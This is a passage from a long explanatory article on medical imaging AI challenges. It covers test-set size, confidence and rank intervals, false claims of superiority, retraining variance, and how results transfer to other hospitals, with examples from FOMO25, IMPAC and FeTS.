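If s = 0.15, r = 0.8 and there are 62 test cases, the standard error is 0.012, which is larger than a lead of 0.01. With no prior reason to prefer either program, there is about a 20% chance that B is really at least as good as A. With 620 cases, the standard error falls to 0.0038 and the chance to under 1%. If the two programs had been tested on separate groups of 62 patients, r would be 0 and the chance would be about 36%.

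The assumed s = 0.15 is larger than both standard deviations that El Jurdi, Varoquaux and Colliot (2023) reported in *Confidence Intervals for Performance Estimates in Brain MRI Segmentation*, where they trained nnU-Net on two brain tasks. Dice had a standard deviation of 0.028 over 110 test cases for the front part of the hippocampus, which has much the same shape in everyone, and 0.119 over 334 cases for the swelling around gliomas. Dice varies more for small metastases, which a program may miss altogether, and the calculations in the previous section assumed 0.25 for them.

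The table gives the smallest lead that would be significant at the 5% level, with r = 0.8 throughout:

| Test cases | s = 0.03 | s = 0.15 | s = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 0.005 | 0.024 | 0.039 |
| 102 (median challenge task) | 0.004 | 0.018 | 0.031 |
| 303 (BraTS metastases, 2025) | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| 800 (BraTS gliomas, 2025 plan) | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.011 |

A few dozen cases are therefore enough to separate programs in a challenge on the hippocampus, whereas even 800 are not enough to confirm a lead of 0.01 in one on metastases. These thresholds are also too low for planning a test set, because if the true difference is exactly at the threshold, the measured lead will fall short of it half the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference must be about 1.4 times the threshold.

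Distance scores are less precise than Dice scores. In the glioma experiment, HD95 averaged 7.7 mm with a standard deviation of 10.6 mm. The width of its confidence interval was 29% of the average, compared with 3% for Dice on the same outlines.

### Why classification needs more cases

Each patient gives much more information in a segmentation test than in a classification test, because a Dice score summarises thousands of voxels, while a classification is either right or wrong. El Jurdi and colleagues estimate that a confidence interval one percentage point wide requires 100 to 200 segmentation cases when scores vary little between patients, and more than 1,000 when they vary widely. For classification, they cite a figure of around 10,000.

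*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the difference on 24 tasks with 19 programs each. Segmentation typically needed about 50 cases for an interval 0.1 wide, and classification needed about 250.

They also tested how reliable common methods of calculating an interval are. For each program and task, they fitted a smooth curve to the real results and treated it as the truth. They then drew 10,000 artificial test sets of a given size from it and counted how many of the 95% intervals contained the true value. The percentile bootstrap was the most reliable method overall. It redraws the test cases thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting scores.

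With only ten cases, bootstrap intervals for average Dice contained the true value 88% to 89% of the time. An interval based on Student's t distribution, which allows for small samples, did so 92.5% of the time. A more elaborate bootstrap, BCa, worked well for averages, but its intervals for medians became less reliable as test sets grew.

These calculations take seconds, but researchers rarely publish them. El Jurdi and colleagues found confidence intervals or standard errors in 11 of 133 journal papers on 3D segmentation from 2022. In *Confidence intervals uncovered*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024) reviewed 221 segmentation papers from MICCAI 2023. They found confidence intervals in one paper and no measure of variability in more than half.

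### How many claims of superiority could be chance?

To find out how often the missing information matters, the same group examined 347 MICCAI 2023 papers, comprising the same 221 segmentation papers and 126 classification papers, in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, May 2025). More than 80% claimed that a new method outperformed the others, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers supported this claim with a significance test. The median lead over the next-best method was 0.01 in both groups, and the median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation.

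For each paper with enough information, they estimated the probability of a false claim, meaning that the second-ranked method is really as good as the first or better. For segmentation the formula is:

P(false claim) = T( √n × (mean of B − mean of A) / √(s_A² + s_B² − 2 × r × s_A × s_B) )

A is the winning method, B is the runner-up, and s_A and s_B are their standard deviations. T is the cumulative distribution of Student's t with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which converts the number of standard errors into a probability. If the two standard deviations are equal, the expression in brackets is minus the lead divided by the paired standard error. The probability can't exceed 50%, because A came out ahead.

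The number is the probability that A is no better than B, given A's lead. Christodoulou and colleagues calculate it with Bayes' rule, starting from a neutral assumption about the two methods. It resembles a one-sided p-value, but a p-value is the probability of a lead at least this large if A were no better than B.

For classification, they sort the test cases into four groups: both methods right, only A right, only B right, and both wrong. They then draw many sets of possible true proportions that fit these counts and record how often B's accuracy equals or exceeds A's. Applied to the DaT error counts, this method gives a 25% to 43% probability that NavAttack's program is really at least as accurate as The Avengers', depending on how many errors the two programs shared.

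The probability of a false claim was above 5% in 86% of classification papers and 53% of segmentation papers. It was above 30% in 58% of classification papers and 25% of segmentation papers. Christodoulou and colleagues calculate that supporting a lead of 0.01 would require a test set at least eight times the median size for classification (4,000 images) and ten times for segmentation (620).

The 86% is the share of papers in which the risk of a false claim exceeds 5%, not the share of claims that are false. A paper with a 6% risk counts as much as one with a 45% risk. The percentages come from only half of the papers, 43 on classification and 131 on segmentation, because the rest did not report the necessary figures or had no separate test set.

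Even these papers seldom reported everything the formula requires. Christodoulou and colleagues estimated missing standard deviations from the average scores. For segmentation, they took the correlation from the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a ten-organ challenge where the median correlation between 19 teams' programs was 0.67. For classification, they used the overlap in correct answers between five networks on 12 other tasks. The broad conclusion held when they tried lower and higher values.

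Still, a borrowed correlation may be systematically too low, because the new method in a paper is often a modification of the baseline it is compared with, and two such programs probably fail on more of the same patients than programs from rival teams do. If so, the formula exaggerates the risk. But it also does not account for researchers who try many versions on the test set and publish the luckiest, which would make the true risk higher.

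These were also conference papers, in which researchers usually run the comparison themselves. A challenge has an independent organiser and often a larger test set, so its results should be more reliable, and the 53% can't be assumed to apply. Organisers also have every team's score on every case, so they don't need to take a correlation from elsewhere. The group's online tool, the DKFZ *False claims estimator*, accepts a file with one row per test case and uses the actual agreement between the two methods.

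### Rank intervals

With more than two teams, organisers may also want to know how secure each place is. Wiesenfarth and colleagues' challengeR, a free package for the statistics program R, estimates this in four steps:

1. Draw as many patients as there are in the test set, at random and with replacement, keeping all the teams' scores for a patient together.
2. Rank the teams on the redrawn patients by the challenge's own rule.
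3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Report the middle 95% of each team's ranks as its interval.

Keeping the scores together makes this a paired comparison as well. (Maier-Hein and colleagues used the same kind of redrawing in 2018 to show how insecure most first places were.)

Wiesenfarth and colleagues show why such intervals are needed with two invented challenges, each with five programs and 50 cases. In one, the programs' scores lie in separate bands, from 0.9–1 for the best program to 0.5–0.6 for the worst. In the other, all the scores come from the same distribution, so the order is due to chance. Both challenges produce the same final ranking, but across bootstrap samples the programs keep their places in the first and constantly swap them in the second.

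Real challenges fall between these extremes. In one Decathlon task with many test cases, the winner came first in all 1,000 bootstrap samples. In another, with ten cases, one program's rank interval ran from fourth to thirteenth place. Wiesenfarth and colleagues add that the bootstrap is unreliable with so few cases, since it can only resample those same cases.

A challenge ranking can be very stable. For the 2023 BraTS inpainting task, *The Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) Challenge* reports that three of the five entries kept their places in all 1,000 redraws and the other two rarely changed places. More often, only part of the ranking is clear. In MARIO, a 2024 eye-disease challenge with 34 patients in its main test set, the top two teams stood apart, but the intervals for third to ninth place overlapped (Zeghlache, Brahim and colleagues, 2025, *Deep Learning for Retinal Degeneration Assessment*).

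### Groups of equals

The programs in such a table can't always be divided into separate groups of equals, because two programs can differ significantly from each other even when neither differs significantly from a third. Suppose a test set can confirm leads of 0.011 or more, and three programs score 0.700, 0.692 and 0.684. The middle program is not significantly different from either of the others, but the best is significantly ahead of the worst.

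A challenge can rank teams by how many rivals they significantly beat, but a team ranked above another is not necessarily significantly better than it. One team may significantly beat five rivals and another four without a significant difference between the two, as *Robust Medical Instrument Segmentation Challenge 2019* (2020) notes about its own table.

Programs whose scores don't differ significantly also aren't necessarily equal, since the test set may be too small to detect a difference between them.

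Many challenges use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for these comparisons. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) points out that this test measures how consistent a difference is across images, not how large it is. The clean-up method in the 2025 glioma experiments raised average Dice but worsened the average rank, so a Wilcoxon test could favour the version with the lower average. Organisers who rank by average Dice should instead test the difference between averages, for example with a paired bootstrap.

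### Many teams, many comparisons

Ten teams make 45 pairs. If all ten programs were equally good and the organisers tested every pair at the 5% level, they would expect two or three "significant" differences from chance alone.

The problem is worst when comparing the top and bottom programs in the table. With 62 cases, s = 0.15 and r = 0.8, the average Dice scores of ten equally good programs would typically span 0.026. A single comparison needs a difference of only 0.024 for significance, so the difference between the top and bottom programs would often be significant even though they are equally good.

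challengeR's default remedy in its significance maps is Holm's procedure. For 45 pairs, the software compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 45, or 0.0011, the next smallest with 0.05 / 44, and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. This keeps the chance of even one false difference in the whole table below 5%. The price is that the procedure overlooks more real differences. Organisers who only want to know whether the winner is better than the other nine can save some of that price by planning nine comparisons instead of 45.

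Correcting for the number of teams doesn't correct for the number of versions each team tried.

### Training the same program again

All these methods resample the patients but keep the trained programs fixed. If a team retrained its network with the same code and data, it would usually get a slightly different program, because training starts from random numbers, shuffles the cases and alters the images at random. Researchers control this randomness with a seed, the number that starts the random-number generator.

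Results can vary between training runs even when the seed is fixed. *Medical Image Segmentation* reports that, in a task of outlining growths in the bowel, repeating one training run with the same seed changed Dice by 0.004 on the validation images and by up to 0.013 on images from other sources. The seed did not control every random alteration of the images or every calculation on the graphics processor.

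*Uncertain but Useful* (2025) compares FastSurfer, a neural network that divides a brain MRI scan into anatomical regions, with FreeSurfer, an older program that doesn't use deep learning. In every region of the cortex, retraining FastSurfer with different random seeds or tiny rounding errors changed its results more than rounding errors changed FreeSurfer's. In the 33 deeper regions, the changes were mostly similar in size.

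Variation between random seeds can be as large as the improvement a paper reports. *Efficient Dermoscopic Lesion Segmentation via Multi-Directional State-Space Modeling and Frequency-Aware Boundary Refinement* reports that its new network beat a standard one on photographs of skin by an average of 0.0010 Dice over three seeds. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.0005 to 0.0011, and with one seed the new network came last of the three networks compared. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* notes that even a much larger gain, 0.0202, could be due to seed variation, because each figure came from a single training run.

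Researchers can also exploit the variation between random seeds. *An Analysis of Loss Functions for Heavily Imbalanced Lesion Segmentation* trained each method with five seeds, and the results overlapped so much that a researcher could reverse the conclusion by comparing a favoured method's best seed with a rival's worst.

A larger test set does not help with this. Suppose that retraining changes a program's average Dice with a standard deviation of 0.005, an assumption within the range of these examples. The difference between two programs, each trained once, then varies by √2 × 0.005, or 0.007. Combined with the paired standard error for 620 cases, the total is:

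√(0.0038² + 0.007²) = 0.008

The chance that a lead of 0.01 is false is under 1% when comparing the two finished programs, but about 11% when comparing the two methods that produced them.

Which figure applies depends on whether the question is about a trained model or the whole learning procedure, a distinction made by André and colleagues. A hospital installs one particular trained model, so it needs only the uncertainty from patients. A researcher choosing a method to build on also needs to know how much the result changes with retraining. Averaging many models makes the result less dependent on any one training run, and winning entries commonly do this. In the DaT challenge, The Avengers averaged 100 models and paulonium averaged 50.

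The choice of training data can matter far more than the seed, and can even reverse a difference that is clearly significant on the test cases. *MIRTO* (2026) compares four methods that learn what healthy brains look like on MRI and then mark anything unusual. With one set of healthy scans, REFLECT scored 0.042 lower on Dice than UCCD (95% interval 0.025 to 0.060). When all the methods learned from a different set, REFLECT scored 0.100 higher than UCCD (0.079 to 0.121).

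### Differences that matter to patients

With enough cases, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. With 10,000 patients and the same s and r as before, a test could confirm a lead of 0.002 in Dice. We can't tell from the average score alone whether a difference that small matters medically.

A lead of 0.01 can reflect a trivial difference or a serious one. On a spherical tumour 3 cm across, a program loses about 0.01 by drawing the edge 0.1 mm too far out all the way round. That is a tenth of the width of a BraTS voxel and far less than the difference between two careful readers, and no radiotherapist would notice it. But a program would also fall 0.01 behind if it matched its rival on 99 patients and completely missed the hundredth patient's tumour, which the rival outlined perfectly. That patient could miss out on treatment.

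Organisers can partly address this by deciding, before they see any results, the smallest difference that would matter, and then comparing the whole confidence interval with it. Suppose they choose 0.01. In the skin study, the interval for the lead over the standard network ran from −0.0054 to 0.0070 on 400 images. It lies entirely within 0.01 of zero, so for practical purposes the networks are equally good on images like those. A lead of 0.01 on 62 brain scans, with s = 0.15 and r = 0.8, has an interval from about −0.014 to 0.034. Neither lead is statistically significant, but the interval for the brain scans includes both improvements and losses large enough to matter.

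In the DaT challenge, a doctor would gain nothing from one fewer error in 524 scans. Better calibration could be useful, since a doctor who is told that a scan is 60% likely to be abnormal may order another test or wait, and will decide badly if the true figure is 90%. The programs would be most useful on scans that specialists themselves find hard to read. SFMN and DrivenData, which launched the challenge, estimate that nearly one in five scans are this hard, which would be about 105 in a test set of 524. If a program got 30% of those wrong, the standard error of its error rate would be 4.5 percentage points, more than three times as large as for the whole set. The organisers would need many more difficult scans to find out which program helps most with them.

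## Does the result hold at other hospitals and in other patients?

A confidence interval for a test score accounts for chance differences between patients of the same kind, but not for a change of hospital. The interval for the winner of the DaT Parkinson's Challenge, for example, applies only to patients like those at the centres that supplied the scans. The result could be quite different at a centre with another camera or mix of patients. Researchers call such a difference between the training data and the data a program is later used on *domain shift*.

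### What changes from one hospital to the next

MRI brightness has no fixed unit, so the same healthy tissue can have a value of 300 on one scanner and 900 on another. Programs usually rescale each scan to a common range, which removes the overall difference in brightness but not differences in contrast between tissues. That contrast depends partly on the magnet's strength (1.5 or 3 tesla in most hospitals).

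Hospitals also choose their own sequence, meaning the timing of the radio pulses and the thickness of the slices. *Standardized Assessment of Automatic Segmentation of White Matter Hyperintensities* (Kuijf, Biesbroek and colleagues, 2019) describes a challenge with FLAIR scans from five scanners. The interval between pulses ranged from 4.8 to 11 seconds and the slice thickness from 0.56 to 3 mm. The organisers converted the thin slices to 3 mm, partly to make the scans more alike. A hospital that skipped this step would give the programs images unlike any in their training data.

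Patients also differ between hospitals. In FOMO25, the people with meningiomas were 48 years old on average in the Indian training cases and 67 in the Danish test cases. Older brains have more shrinkage and more damage from other causes, which a program may mistake for the disease it is meant to detect. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) describes such an error in the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, in which hospitals on six continents tested programs on their own patients. The best program marked bright areas from an unrelated condition as swelling around the tumour.

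Finally, annotators have different habits. Zenk and colleagues found 43 cases in which an annotator had labelled blood as enhancing tumour, probably because both look bright after an injection of contrast agent. If annotators do this at one hospital but not another, a program's score will differ between the two even if its outlines are equally good at both.

Some tasks are less sensitive to changes in hospital or patient. In LUMIR, teams trained programs to align brain scans using 4,014 unlabelled images, and the organisers then tested the programs on other diseases, scanning protocols and species. *Beyond the LUMIR challenge* reports that the deep-learning methods still worked well under most of these changes. One likely reason is that a program that aligns two scans can compare them directly and doesn't have to recognise a disease.

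### New scanners at a familiar hospital

The challenge that Kuijf and colleagues describe comes closest to changing only the scanner between training and testing. Teams had to outline white matter hyperintensities, bright patches on FLAIR scans that are common in older people and play a role in stroke and dementia. The 60 training cases came from three 3-tesla scanners, one each in Utrecht, Singapore and Amsterdam. Of the 110 test cases, 30 came from each of those scanners and ten from each of two others in Amsterdam, a 1.5-tesla machine and a combined PET and MRI machine.

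All the patients came from memory clinics or a study that recruited from them. One expert drew every reference outline and a second checked it, so annotation habits didn't change with the scanner. The organisers ran each team's container on one patient at a time, without specifying which scanner had produced the images.

Besides the main ranking, the organisers ranked the 20 programs on robustness. They took each program's median score on each of the five scanners and calculated how much those medians varied. The less they varied, the higher the program ranked:

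| Team | Main ranking | Average Dice | Lesions found | Robustness ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sysu_media | 1 | 0.80 | 84% | 2 |
| cian | 2 | 0.78 | 83% | 5 |
| nlp_logix | 3 | 0.77 | 73% | 7 |
| nic-vicorob | 4 | 0.77 | 75% | 11 |
| lrde | 7 | 0.73 | 63% | 17 |
| ipmi-bern | 9 | 0.69 | 44% | 1 |
| achilles | 11 | 0.63 | 45% | 3 |
| knight | 15 | 0.70 | 25% | 4 |

The winner did well in the robustness ranking, but the next three teams all fell. Kuijf and colleagues conclude that not every method generalises to unseen scanners. The ranking is weak evidence for this because it also counts differences between the three scanners in the training set, and a median over ten patients is imprecise. Programs that are equally poor on every scanner can also rank high. For example, the knight program came fourth despite missing three quarters of the lesions.

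The organisers used the STAPLE algorithm to merge the outlines from the four best programs. The merged result varied less between scanners than that of any single program, and it would have come second in the main ranking.

A failure on the new scanners could hardly have shown up in the main ranking, because only 20 of the 110 test cases came from them. If a program's Dice score had dropped by 0.20 on all 20, its average over the full test set would have dropped by less than 0.04.

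### FOMO25: from India and Boston to Denmark

FOMO25 went well beyond a change of scanner and tested whether foundation models work on ordinary hospital scans from another country when few labelled cases are available. A foundation model is a network that first learns from a large collection of unlabelled data, for example by filling in hidden parts of a scan. A team then fine-tunes it by training it further on labelled cases for a particular task.

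Teams in the Method Track could pretrain only on FOMO60K, a set of 60,529 scans from 11,187 people that the organisers assembled from 16 public sources, while teams in the Open Track could use any data. For fine-tuning, every team received the same few cases. Those for infarcts and meningiomas came from hospitals in India, and those for estimating age came from Boston. All the validation and test cases came from Danish hospitals. The organisers evaluated 19 models from 16 teams.

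Munk and colleagues compared these models with two baselines that had no pretraining. One learned from the same Indian or American cases as the teams. The other, a local baseline, learned from the Danish validation cases. The baseline scores in this table follow from the gains that they report:

| Task | Fine-tuning cases | Test cases | Baseline, same cases as teams | Local baseline | Best Method Track model |
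|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infarct (AUROC) | 21 | 320 | 0.58 | 0.68 (80 cases) | 0.789 |
| Meningioma (Dice) | 23 | 107 | 0.09 | 0.24 (25 cases) | 0.261 |
| Age (average error, years) | 200 | 800 | 16.8 | 13.1 (200 cases) | 11.0 |

On each task, the best pretrained model beat even the baseline trained on Danish scans. Munk and colleagues conclude that a well-tuned foundation model can overcome the differences between scans from different continents.

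The comparison makes the foundation models look somewhat better than they are, because a different team had the best model for each task, and choosing the best of ten after seeing the results favours models that did well by chance. Overall, 16 of the 19 models ranked above the first baseline, but only two ranked above the local baseline, and only FOMO2JOMO did so significantly. In the Open Track, the local baseline came first.

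The local baseline was also weak. Munk and colleagues describe its training set as notably larger than the fine-tuning set, but that is true only for infarcts. For meningiomas it had 25 cases against 23, and for age both had 200. A hospital with several hundred labelled scans could probably train a much better program. Munk and colleagues acknowledge that FOMO25 doesn't show how useful pretraining is when labels are plentiful. The lowest error in estimating age, 6.8 years, came from an Open Track entry, and they attribute that result to a large labelled data set.

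### How much of the failure is domain shift?

The two baselines used the same methods and, for two tasks, about the same number of cases, so comparing them gives the clearest measure of domain shift in FOMO25. Using Danish scans instead of Indian ones raised the Dice score for meningioma from 0.09 to 0.24, and using them instead of Boston scans cut the error in estimated age by 3.7 years.

The Danish training cases may have helped with predicting age mainly by supplying the right average age. The people in the Boston set were 62 years old on average, and those in the Danish test set were 49. If the Danish ages roughly follow a bell curve, a program that ignored the scans and always answered 62 would be wrong by about 17 years on average, and one that always answered 49 would be wrong by about 14. That difference is almost as large as the one between the two baselines. Only six of the ten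 Method Track models did better than always answering 49.

For meningiomas, domain shift can't be the main reason for the low scores, because training on Danish scans still gave a Dice of only 0.24. There were only 25 cases, and the teams had no scans with contrast agent, which doctors normally rely on to see where a meningioma ends. The best program's outlines overlapped too little with the reference outlines to be usable for planning treatment.

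FOMO25 also cannot show which part of the shift lowered performance, because country, scanners, patients and the way the organisers selected cases all changed together. For meningiomas, the type of scan changed too. About two thirds of the Indian cases included a T2\*-weighted scan, while 85% of the Danish test cases had a newer variant called SWI instead. Annotation habits probably mattered less, since the same two doctors labelled the infarcts and meningiomas from both countries.

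No team saw a Danish scan, but teams could submit to the Danish validation leaderboard as often as they liked, and the organisers received 322 containers there. Any team could therefore keep the version that scored best on Danish patients. A hospital that downloads a finished program gets one that hasn't been tuned to its own patients in this way.

Munk and colleagues also compared how teams had pretrained their models. Models that had learned to fill in hidden parts of a scan tended to do better at outlining, and those that had also learned to tell scans of different people apart tended to do better at classification. Larger networks and longer pretraining brought no clear benefit. These are only correlations, based on one outlining task, one classification task and 19 models that differed in many other ways. The organisers ran finished programs, so they couldn't separate the effect of pretraining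 from that of fine-tuning, engineering effort or computing power.

### What FOMO26 changed

The 2026 edition partly addresses that last problem. FOMO26's *The Foundation Model Challenge for Brain MRI at MICCAI 2026* lists seven tasks. Three continue from 2025, and two of the new ones cover the nerve involved in trigeminal neuralgia (a facial pain disorder) and polymicrogyria (a rare malformation of the brain's surface).

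The sixth task uses linear probing, which does not allow fine-tuning. The network stays as it was after pretraining, and a simple linear rule must separate the categories using the network's output, so a good result depends on what the network learned beforehand. The seventh task repeats this test for different demographic groups, which could reveal a model that works well on average but poorly for, say, older women.

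*FOMO26*, the registered design by Cerri, Munk and colleagues, specifies 318,877 pretraining scans from almost 60,000 people, about five times as many scans as in 2025. The hidden test sets were to come from several institutions, with several hundred to several thousand cases per task. Keeping the first three tasks allows comparison between years, but the effects of country and scanner will be hard to separate unless the organisers report results for each scanner or hospital.

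The organisers scheduled the FOMO26 results for the October conference. Their full analysis of FOMO25 appeared about six months after that year's event, so a comparable paper on FOMO26 may not come out until spring 2027.

### IMPAC: one new hospital without a fall, and one new study with a large one

A new hospital doesn't always lower a score. In the 2018 Imaging-Psychiatry Challenge (IMPAC), teams tried to tell autistic people from others using structural and functional MRI. *Insights from an autism imaging biomarker challenge* (Traut, Heuer and colleagues, 2022) reports 589 submissions from 61 teams. The teams developed their programs on scans of 1,150 people from ABIDE, a public collection from 24 centres. The organisers ranked the submissions on scans of 967 other people, some from ABIDE and some from the Robert Debré Hospital in Paris, which had contributed no scans to the training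 set.

The organisers combined the ten best programs into one, which had an AUROC of 0.80. The median AUROC was 0.809 for the Paris patients, compared with 0.768 for the private cases from ABIDE. Paris was also the only centre with a 1.5-tesla scanner, so neither a new hospital nor a weaker magnet visibly lowered the AUROC.

(The Paris result nearly had a flaw of its own. The organisers had overlooked 56 people from that hospital who also appeared in ABIDE, and found the mistake only after choosing the winners. They removed the duplicates before calculating these figures, and the order of the ten best programs changed only moderately.)

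After the challenge, Traut and colleagues tested the combined program on 628 people from EU-AIMS, a separate European study. The AUROC fell by 0.08, to 0.721. With groups of this size, that is about three standard errors, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Traut and colleagues suspect it is related to IQ, which averaged 104 among the EU-AIMS controls and 112 to 113 among the controls in the challenge.

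Age could also have contributed. In the private test set, the controls were six years older on average than the autistic people, whereas in EU-AIMS the two groups were almost the same age. If some programs partly detected age, they would have done better on the private set. This is probably a small part of the explanation, because the groups were also nearly the same age in the public data, so programs were unlikely to learn from it that younger people are more often autistic.

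Scores on the public data were poor predictors of performance on either test. Every program with a public AUROC above 0.8 did worse on the private cases, while those with lower public scores did about as well as before. The programs still ranked in roughly the same order on EU-AIMS as on the private set, so a ranking can hold in new patients even when the scores change.

### FeTS: 41 programs at 32 hospitals

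FeTS 2022 is the largest test of this kind on brain tumours. Most hospitals can't easily share patients' scans, so the organisers sent the programs to the hospitals instead. Staff at each site ran them on their own patients' scans and returned only scores and some anonymous information about the data. The test covered 2,625 patients at 32 institutions, 24 of which had contributed no training data. The 1,251 training cases came from BraTS 2021.

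Only five teams entered this part of FeTS, so the organisers added 36 programs from BraTS 2021. The BraTS programs took the first six places, and the best three FeTS entries came seventh to ninth. FeTS teams had the advantage of knowing which institution each training case came from, but none developed a method that used this information. One FeTS team's program adjusted itself to each new hospital's images, and it came ninth.

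The top program had a median Dice above 0.9 at most hospitals, compared with an average of about 0.83 between human raters, a figure cited by Zenk and colleagues. But at a few sites the programs did noticeably worse, mostly on the tumour core and the enhancing tumour. Some of these failures were at hospitals that had supplied training cases, so a lack of training data from a hospital can't explain all of them.

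The leading programs also scored similarly to one another at each hospital, but their scores varied much more between hospitals. A hospital where the winner did badly would therefore have gained little by installing the runner-up instead. Whether any of the programs works well on its patients matters more to that hospital than how the leading ones ranked.

The newly recruited hospitals drew their reference outlines by correcting drafts from three programs trained on BraTS data. This may have favoured similar programs and made them seem to work better at new hospitals than they do. An organiser checked 1,201 cases that 16 institutions could share after the challenge and found major errors in 125 (10.4%), including empty outlines and duplicate scans. Removing these cases didn't change the results significantly. If the other hospitals made mistakes at the same rate, roughly 150 of their cases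 also have major errors.

### How an average can hide a failing hospital

Suppose a program has an average Dice of 0.90 at 31 hospitals and 0.50 at another that contributed 40 patients. Its average over all 2,625 patients is 0.894, which looks like a success. Someone who saw only the leaderboard would not know that about half the volume of the program's outlines was wrong at the last hospital.

An average can still be a reasonable way to choose between programs, especially if they all struggle at the same sites, but it is a poor guide to how a program will perform at a particular hospital. Organisers can reduce this problem by publishing results for each site, including the worst one. Zenk and colleagues did this with a chart showing every program's results at every hospital.

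The score at the worst hospital can mislead, because when many hospitals each contribute few patients, one will look bad by chance. If a program is equally good at 32 hospitals with ten patients each, and Dice scores vary between patients with a standard deviation of 0.15, the lowest hospital average will typically be about 0.10 below the true value. With 80 patients each, the gap shrinks to about 0.035. Organisers should report the number of patients and a confidence interval for each hospital.

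Federated testing, in which programs are sent to hospitals, makes it possible to include many more sites. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* describes a platform that FeTS used, and reports further pilot studies on brain tumours, the pancreas and surgery. The main drawbacks are the time and coordination required. In FeTS, setting up the software took weeks, and five institutions could run only some of the programs, mostly because of incompatible graphics processors. The organisers also couldn't see most of the scans, so they often couldn't find out why a program had failed.

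Zenk and colleagues suggest using such tests as a second phase, after an ordinary challenge has identified the promising programs. They also found an easy way to look for bad reference outlines, which is to check the cases on which a leading program scored lowest. The lowest-scoring fifth contained more than half of the major errors. Reviewers would also need to check cases on which the program scored well, or the corrections would favour that program.

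The most direct check is for a hospital to test the program on its own recent patients before using it. This takes fewer cases than ranking programs does. With 20 patients and a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% interval for average Dice extends about 0.07 either way, which is narrow enough to tell 0.90 from 0.50 but far too wide to confirm a lead of 0.01. A small local test can still miss rare failures, and staff would have to repeat it after replacing a scanner or changing an MRI sequence.

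### Sub-Saharan Africa

Hospitals that differ most from those in the training data would benefit most from such tests, but challenges seldom include them and hardly ever include African hospitals. The BraTS task on sub-Saharan Africa addresses this gap. Jaheen, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) explain in *EMedNeXt* that scanners in low-income regions often produce poorer images and that there are few specialists to interpret them.

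Their own program reached an average lesion-wise Dice of 0.897 on the hidden validation cases of the 2025 task. Its NSD was 0.541 at a tolerance of 0.5 mm and 0.84 at 1 mm, the width of a BraTS voxel, which means that much of the boundary disagreement was smaller than one voxel.

This is encouraging, but it isn't evidence that a program developed elsewhere works in Africa. Jaheen and colleagues designed theirs for these scans, and validation scores can be too high when a team has adjusted its program to improve them. To measure any drop in performance, organisers would have to run the same program on scans from African and other patients, with reference outlines from the same annotators.

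### From a winning program to a working one

All these tests used scans that hospitals had already collected, and no patient's treatment depended on the result. *The Federated Tumor Segmentation Challenge 2027*, the design for a future edition, says that the performance of winning programs on real clinical data "often remains unclear". That edition will focus on how hospitals can train a shared program without pooling their scans. It will also test the teams' training methods on a second task, which the teams won't know in advance, but the result won't count towards the ranking.

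Researchers have put programs from BraTS to practical use. *Validation of open-source deep learning segmentation tools for automated glioma volumetry* describes the FeTS tool, which combines three of them behind a graphical interface. Hospitals in the FeTS project corrected draft outlines produced by the tool, so it evidently works well enough to provide a starting point, but this doesn't show how it affects patients.

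To test whether a challenge result holds for its own patients, a hospital would need a prospective study. The hospital would choose a program in advance, run it on every suitable new patient, and record how often doctors accept its outlines, how long they spend correcting them and whether the outlines change the treatment. The study would also have to include patients whom challenge organisers tend to leave out, such as those who moved during the scan or have a second brain disease.

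## What does a win show about the method, or about the AI agent that built it?

A hospital can use a winning program without knowing why it won, but a researcher who wants to build on it needs to know. The ranking is little help because it compares complete entries, each combining a network design with the team's training data, scan preparation, settings, post-processing and computing power. If two entries differ in all of these, their scores can't show which difference mattered.

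The same problem arises when the entry is built by an AI agent, a language model that plans, writes and runs code by itself over many steps. A good score may be due to the language model, the software that directs it, the tools it can use, or solutions it has already read.

### What winners do differently

Eisenmann, Reinke and colleagues (2023), in *Why is the winner the best?*, looked for an answer by questioning the teams. They studied all 80 competitions at two conferences in 2021. In the main survey they compared 22 winners with the other participants, who all answered before they knew their final places:

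| | Winners | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work before deciding to submit | 120 | 56 |
| Share of development time spent analysing failures | 10% | 5% |
| Felt they had enough development time | 86% | 66% |
| Said they wanted to win | 64% | 40% |

Winners also used more ensembles, which average the predictions of several models. For example, they were 2.5 times as likely to combine different kinds of model.

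Of the more than 100 characteristics that Eisenmann and colleagues collected, eight differed significantly between winners and others, but none of the eight remained significant after correction for the number of tests. With only 22 winners, the survey could easily have missed real differences. A real difference also need not be a cause of winning, since a strong group may both win more often and have more hours to spare.

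A second survey asked 38 winners what had made them successful. They gave the highest ratings to analysing failures, knowing the state of the art and designing the method around the challenge's metrics. All of them had used augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), but 85% of the participants in the main survey had too, so augmentation can't explain much about who won.

The typical participant used 267 hours of GPU (graphics processor) time across all attempts, and 24 hours to train the final submission. A paper that reports only the final training run therefore leaves out most of the computing behind its result.

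Eisenmann and colleagues also asked the organisers, who said that 43% of the winning programs exceeded the previous state of the art and that 11% of the competitions had solved the underlying problem. Several organisers noted that simple methods such as nnU-Net kept beating complex ones.

### New designs against a well-tuned baseline

nnU-Net builds on the U-Net, a convolutional network, which detects patterns by sliding small filters across an image. Many later papers claimed to beat it with newer designs, such as transformers or Mamba, which processes an image as a long sequence. Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *nnU-Net Revisited*, argued that many of these papers had credited the design with gains from other sources. Some had used extra training data or a larger computing budget than the baseline. Others had compared an ensemble of 20 models with leaderboard entries that used no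 such ensemble.

They retrained 19 configurations on six public data sets, using the same type of GPU and the same division of the cases. These are some of the results for brain tumours (BraTS 2021) and for kidneys and kidney tumours (KiTS 2023):

| Configuration | Dice, brain tumours | Dice, kidneys | Training time (GPU hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original nnU-Net | 0.912 | 0.860 | 9 |
| Largest new nnU-Net | 0.912 | 0.887 | 66 |
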